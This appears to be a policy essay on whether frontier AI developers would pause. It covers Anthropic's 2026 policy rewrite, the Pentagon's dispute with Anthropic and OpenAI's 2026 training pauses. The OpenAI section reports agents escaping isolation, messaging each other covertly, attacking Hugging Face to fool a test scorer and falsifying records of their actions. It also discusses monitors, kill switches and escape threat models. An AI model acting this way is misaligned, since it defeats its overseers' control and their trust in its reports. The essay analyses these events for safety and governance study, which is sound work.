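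Meanwhile Anthropic loosened the text in smaller ways. In October 2024 it repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It also began requiring full assessments every six months instead of every three. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

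Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change. For instance, fixed tests go out of date quickly, and its teams had rushed their work to meet frequent deadlines. But each change also left outsiders with less to check, because it is much harder to judge whether a company's argument was good enough than to see whether it ran a named test by a certain date.

Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for AI research. On February 10, 2026, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of two such thresholds, the ability to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher (Anthropic, 2026). It conceded that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

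### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a complete rewrite. The table compares it with the earlier versions on the points that matter for a pause.

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 (2023 to 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or holds the model back | Anthropic explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
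| Status of the most demanding safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic must make its own models safe whatever rivals do | Rivals' position and safeguards decide whether Anthropic must delay |
| Anthropic's own safety plans | Conditions for training and launching models | Public goals on which Anthropic grades itself |

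Anthropic wrote of its recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

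The first of these promises resembles the pause Bostrom favors, in which a front-runner uses its lead to work on safety. But both promises require evidence about what rivals are doing in private, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. Neither covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. In that situation, the policy lets Anthropic decide whether to pause. An April 2026 update made clear that the company can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as it could without any policy.

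OpenAI had already added an exception to its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

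OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in force until a rival does something specific. Anthropic's rewrite reversed that default, so its strictest safeguards apply only when certain conditions about its rivals are met. Anthropic also acted on a forecast, writing that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's clause is tighter, but if each developer has only to be somewhat safer than the worst one, a single reckless release could lower the requirements across the industry.

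### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Stronger models also exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic could add safeguards as a precaution, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

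Governments had also moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would prompt them to act, but American policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. The highest safeguards now looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

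Anthropic's broadest argument, made in writing, was that if one developer stops to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told *TIME* unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

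The security problem is real. A company that promises to stop unless it meets an impossible standard has promised to stop until the standard becomes possible, if that ever happens. But Anthropic made that promise, which was valuable only for cases where it could not comply, and withdrew it when it saw such a case coming. Anthropic could also have made the argument about competitors in 2023, when it already had rivals. By 2026 a pause had become more likely and more expensive, and governments had not provided the help Anthropic expected.

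Some people dispute that this counts as breaking a promise. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought it more honest to withdraw the commitments openly than to break them silently later, and much better than changing the text just before a release. But in a follow-up post, Mowshowitz maintained that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. These points can both be right, since the policy included the warning, but someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause clause had reason to expect it to last longer than two and a half years.

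### Reaching the research threshold

Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold closest to where a late pause would begin. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the threshold is met if a set of models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating research.

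The acceleration counts only if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities advance at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. That rate must also be twice the fastest rate sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

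Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples the computing power it uses and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective resources then grow by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two, so a company progressing at double speed must increase them about 81-fold in a single year. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily achieve this, because twice the research effort does not always bring twice the progress.

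The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

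Anthropic made the announcement in its prospectus, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how one paragraph on risk changed across three versions of the document. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it reported that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than by what it had observed in current ones. An assessment it had published the day before concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold and did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

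Four days before the announcement, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had passed the policy's threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study, and relied on the published findings and the policy's wording. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarizes those findings as a pace about twice that of a year earlier.

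It makes sense for Anthropic to use expectations in a safety rule, because by the time a faster trend shows up in test results, the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a measurement, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them.

### What the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under its plans, it would undertake ambitious security research and keep central records of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behavior by employees or other AI systems. It would also examine its models systematically for dangerous goals, publish its progress and submit its Risk Reports to outside review. One planned measure was already in place. On October 6, almost three months early, Anthropic completed an automated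 system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The company's aim was to match the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws.

The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to make a strong case that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its chief executive could not misuse them, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. It should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic has not promised to meet this standard before continuing.

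Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would probably have decided differently. That policy's higher threshold for AI research also concerned a dramatic acceleration, and it required safeguards. If Anthropic had judged that it had met the threshold and the safeguards were not ready, it would have had to pause. The old clause might not have applied, because the definition has changed and Anthropic had never fully worked out the safeguards for the highest levels. But the company removed the clause in February and announced in November that it had met a threshold of the same kind.

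Later in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and he described the delay as voluntary. His announcement came in an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it looks best when someone makes it but no longer does when the time comes to carry it out. The person need not have lied or changed their values, because the costs and benefits of keeping to the plan may have changed.

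A developer that weighs only its own interests keeps a promise to pause if

*P* + *R* > *G*

where *P* is the expected penalty for breaking the promise, *R* is the value to the developer of the risk it avoids by stopping, and *G* is what it gains by continuing. The expected penalty is the chance that others detect the breach multiplied by what detection would cost.

This illustration uses invented figures, in billions of dollars. The developer is worth 50 when it makes the promise, and a pause would lower its chance of ruin by two percentage points, so *R* is 1. Near human level, the developer is worth 500, and the same two-point reduction makes *R* 10. Over the same period, the gain from continuing grows from 1 to 40.

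| Situation | Chance of detection | Cost if detected | *P* | *R* | *G* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer makes the promise | 25% | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Keeps it (3 > 1) |
| Near human level | 25% | 20 | 5 | 10 | 40 | Breaks it (15 < 40) |
| Near human level, with inspectors | 90% | 20 | 18 | 10 | 40 | Breaks it (28 < 40) |
| Near human level, with a fine of 30 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | 10 | 40 | Breaks it (22.5 < 40) |
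| Near human level, with inspectors and the fine | 90% | 50 | 45 | 10 | 40 | Keeps it (55 > 40) |
| Near human level, with matching promises by rivals | 25% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 | Keeps it (20 > 10) |

In this example, the developer initially intends to keep its promise. In later years it fears damage to its reputation more and values the avoided risk ten times as highly, but the gain from continuing grows faster than both.

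Inspectors and a fine work only in combination, because even a heavy fine deters little if the developer expects to escape it. Matching promises work mainly by reducing the gain from breaking a promise. If rivals will resume as soon as one developer breaks its word, that developer gets only a short head start. A joint pause also removes more of the danger than a pause by one company, so *R* rises to 15.

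Anthropic's explanation for its rewrite is mostly a claim about *R*. Anthropic argued that a unilateral pause might make the world less safe, so *R* could be close to zero or even negative for a developer that cares about everyone's safety. A skeptic would say that *G* had become too large to resist. Under either explanation, the company would drop the promise while rivals were close behind, so we can't tell from the rewrite alone which is right. A better test would come if the rivals credibly agreed to stop too, because then only the skeptic would expect Anthropic to keep going.

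The illustration also assumes that the developer can escape its promise only by breaking it. Anthropic instead rewrote its promise, losing some trust but facing no penalty for a breach. Under version 3.0, the board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A long notice period, or a rule that an outside body must agree to any weakening, would make it harder to escape a promise this way. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but requiring a developer to publish a policy does little to stop it from removing a particular promise.

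Outside verification has progressed further than law, though it still depends on the company's cooperation. METR examined a large amount of private data and could publish its overall conclusions freely. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The thresholds are also ambiguous. If experts with inside access can't agree whether a company crossed one in July, a regulator would struggle to prove in court that it had.

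Anthropic has since asked for measures that its own promise lacked. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The same month, two senior Anthropic staff urged the leading developers to agree on a verifiable way to slow down or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports. Anthropic still had no such agreement with its rivals when it declared in November that it had met its research threshold.

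## The Pentagon's use of Claude and its dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, the month it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the US armed forces using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and fires on it without a person's approval. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. The dispute bears only indirectly on a pause, because it was about the use of a finished model and Anthropic had not proposed to stop building new ones. But it shows how badly a government can want a frontier model and how it may treat a supplier that refuses some of its demands.

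### What the Pentagon asked for

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic later gave them a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than its other customers get. They could use it to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for the two forbidden purposes. The Pentagon accepted those limits for two years. It cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

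That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording into all the department's contracts for AI services, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Such a clause speeds up adoption because staff who want to put a model to a new use have to check only the law, not each supplier's terms.

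Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued by email that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later observed that the two threats treated the company as both essential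 and a danger to national security.

### The punishment and what it threatened to cost

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump announced the government-wide ban, and about an hour later Hegseth declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. They gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during that time. Some agencies blocked Claude the same day.

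Anthropic estimated that the full sanctions would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. The government could therefore do far more damage through its influence over other companies than by canceling its own orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about how dealing with it might affect them.

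Officials still kept trying to obtain the technology. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, less than two months after Trump vowed that the government would never do business with Anthropic again, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order. Lin took this as a sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. It is also good evidence of military demand for better AI, because part of the national security establishment wanted the better model as soon as it appeared, despite Trump's vow.

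### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump and Hegseth's announcements. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

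One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI were to blame, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

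His ignorance is plausible, because Lin found that once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot see what the military types into it, and cannot change the model or shut it down. The two limits were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing. They also allowed many uses in warfare. Using Claude to help find targets would not have broken the ban on autonomous weapons if a person approved each one.

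The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive, while talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Before the Pentagon imposed any sanctions, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, still counted the episode against the company because the episode had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. A supplier that asks how the military is using its product may therefore look unreliable.

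### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which sent the company to two courts.

| | Law enacted after a 2010 review | Supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose tampering counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First decision | March 26: suspends the sanctions | April 8: leaves the designation in force |
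| Main decision | August 27: the sanctions are unlawful | September 25: the exclusion is lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Result | Blocks this designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them |

In San Francisco, the government had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a war. The government later backed away from its claim that the company had a secret way into deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another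 supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave more weight to the limits that Anthropic trains into its models, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

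The judges also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, and both sides cited the timing. Lin noted that the Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years and acted the day after Amodei criticized it publicly. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused the contract term. The timing fits either account, because Amodei refused the term and criticized the department in the same statement. Katsas's account is more worrying for a company considering any kind of restraint, because it protects the company's speech but allows the department to exclude it for refusing to do something.

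Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It complained in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November, so Anthropic entered December shut out of Pentagon systems, though Lin's ruling protected the rest of its business.

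### What the rival companies did

Hegseth had told Amodei at their February meeting that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In a leaked message to employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". He apologized for the message in March.

By September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic by October and were introducing frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Contract records show that the military has close ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as Anthropic (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity.

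The Pentagon therefore lost a supplier it admired when Anthropic refused, and was inconvenienced for about seven months. If the other companies had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had to accept the limits, do without frontier models, or compel the companies to cooperate. A unilateral pause has the same weakness, because a government that wants a newer model than the pausing company will build can buy one from a competitor.

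### Would a government punish a pause?

Anthropic kept its two limits even though it expected to lose billions, but it gave up its promise to pause in the same month. This is most likely because the limits lost it customers but still let it train its next model, while a pause would have let competitors overtake it. It probably also helped that the limits had been in its military terms from the start and were precise enough that everyone knew what the company was refusing. A developer can therefore keep to a restraint under heavy political pressure, but these limits did nothing to slow the development of AI.

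A company that paused would be in a better legal position in one respect. The 2018 law concerns people who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and a developer that trains no successor has not tampered with anything. The Pentagon could keep using the models it already had. But CCIA, a technology trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. If the Pentagon's contracts required developers to deliver each new generation of models, a company that paused would be refusing a term the Pentagon considers essential, and the appeals court accepted such a refusal as a reason to exclude Anthropic.

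The Defense Production Act might be the greater threat, though Hegseth never used it. He spoke of forcing Anthropic to supply an existing model. Forcing a company to create a better one would be much harder, because its researchers could work slowly or resign. Officials may not need to win in court to make a company comply. Lin suspended the sanctions 27 days after Trump announced them, and by then contractors were looking for ways to stop using Claude. A company with less money or fewer other customers might have given in before Lin ruled.

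But armed forces have their own reasons for caution, because a model that misjudges a target can kill civilians or expose the soldiers who rely on it. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons on the same grounds. Retired senior officers, former service secretaries and former defense secretary Leon Panetta supported Anthropic in court. Commanders who doubted that a human-level system would follow orders might welcome a few months for researchers to study it.

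In this dispute, though, the Pentagon mainly feared that its supplier would refuse, and it responded by finding more willing suppliers. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who backed the department in court, defends that response in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential system. A pause would appeal to officials who think this way only if they came to distrust the AI itself more than the company selling it.

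The government also showed that it can give up a model it values. Agencies cut off Claude within days of Trump's order, and the Pentagon began removing it during a war. A president who came to see further AI development as dangerous might act just as quickly, and judges might show the same deference. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court declined in April to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". But the agencies could switch to other companies' models, so they gave up much less than they would in a halt that covered every developer. The two procurement laws also govern only what the government and its contractors buy, so a president would need some other legal power to stop a company from training a model for private customers.

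## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most capable models because its safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause in such a situation, but had since dropped the promise. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks in the summer and its second lasted up to eleven days in September, while its rivals kept training. The events that led to the pauses began with a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks by themselves.

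### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces much of this to test questions that had no solution. Agents stuck on those questions looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

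Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. But it shared more than a thousand complete transcripts, and METR was satisfied that the report marks every cut that mattered to its conclusions.

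OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. They removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the affected system and let the tests resume. By July 8 the agents had found a new way around the controls. OpenAI noticed this only on July 19, when agents were breaking into its own research computers, and connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

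### The two-week pause

OpenAI first halted any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form and then decided case by case which work could resume.

On August 7 OpenAI announced a separate problem with Astra, its next major model, which had taken no part in the break-in. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "Critical" ability to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, requires safeguards at the Critical level during development, even if the company has no plans to release the model. OpenAI therefore had to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber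 capabilities* (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this was the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on August 18 and gave both events as reasons. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, on its latest models intended for release. After the two weeks, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra remained on hold. Smaller training runs went ahead to test the new safeguards. Other research and customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune (2026).

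During the pause, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which models used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every word or word fragment it processes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Monitoring a model uses about 20% as much computing power as running it.

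Part of this system relies on reading the model's written reasoning. Fortune notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model is really doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

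The decision to stop was OpenAI's. Under its framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. On September 1, 25 days after the first warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first to do so, and assessed whether its safeguards were good enough for release.

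No other developer joined the pause. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### The September halt

On September 20, an agent in training was practicing web searches on a stored copy of the internet. It found a gap in the filter that controlled which addresses it could reach, and contacted a public chatbot on the real internet through that gap. OpenAI stopped that training run. It later stopped all other training, evaluation, and internal use with tools of its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports.

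On Friday, September 25, OpenAI announced that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided on the wider pause hours later. Training resumed on October 1, so the full halt seems to have lasted about six days, and only the one faulty run was idle for much longer.

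Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, which means attacking its own defenses to find weaknesses. It used its strongest models for some of that work. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. This is a small example of the "safety windfall" that Bostrom expects from a late pause, since a weaker model might have missed some of these flaws. However, success at finding security flaws is easy to measure, and it is much harder to tell whether a model would behave well without containment.

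The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on October 23. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

Some of the changes outlasted the halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the halt, argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it, ideally in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in the nuclear and aviation industries. By November the company required safety cases, as well as a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and again before release. *Managing frontier AI risk*,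 OpenAI's fullest account of the new system, describes these rules.

OpenAI now trains frontier models offline, and a run stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had failed in September. Under the November rules, a research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a useful improvement, but the 35 seconds start only after somebody has noticed a problem and ordered a halt.

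### What the delays cost

Reuters reported on September 28, during the halt, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorized tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

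Withholding the model was a decision about a release, so it shows less about OpenAI's willingness to stop training than the two pauses do. But it put income at risk more directly, because OpenAI gave up sales of a finished model over its behavior without knowing when a better one would be ready. In the end, the successor came no more than two months after the planned release.

OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing. A reader of Dickens's post had suggested that a listing would make it harder for a company to pause, and OpenAI paused anyway. Companies delay listings for many reasons, so we can't attribute the whole postponement to the pauses.

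The costs and delays inside the company are easier to connect to its decisions. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it delayed its largest training run by more than the two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for the extra monitoring. These are real sacrifices for a company that competes on the quality of its next model, but they are much smaller than the collapse in profits that Dickens imagines.

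### Would a developer stop after catching its model?

Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, had doubted that even dramatic evidence would stop a developer. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagined a company that catches its AI trying to escape. The AI can do almost all intellectual work and already does much of the company's research. Some employees want to shut it down. Shlegeris thought they might lose the argument to colleagues who reply that the AI was probably imitating stories about rogue machines, that one strange event proves little, and that less careful rivals are close behind.

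Redwood Research had earlier considered a simple rule under which a developer stops using any model it catches trying to escape. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* suggests that this may not be as weak a demand as it seems. A later Redwood essay, *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, urges researchers to plan for developers who knowingly keep using a model that schemes against them. It adds that such a developer might at least devote far more of its resources to the danger.

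OpenAI's conduct fits that last prediction best. It quarantined the weights of the internal model that had driven the attack on Hugging Face, which is close to what the simple rule requires. But that model was for research only, so OpenAI lost research time but no sales. The company spent heavily on isolation and monitoring, then went on training models more capable than the quarantined one. On September 21, the day after the second escape, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed building an automated AI researcher as part of its first goal.

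The evidence in July was also less alarming than in Shlegeris's story. The agents were cheating on a test, and METR did not find that they were trying to seize power or free themselves for good. OpenAI's leaders therefore had an easier excuse to carry on, but they stopped anyway. Nobody at OpenAI needed to settle whether the agents had dangerous goals before agreeing that they should not be able to break into other companies. A pessimist could still say that OpenAI has not yet faced the hard case.

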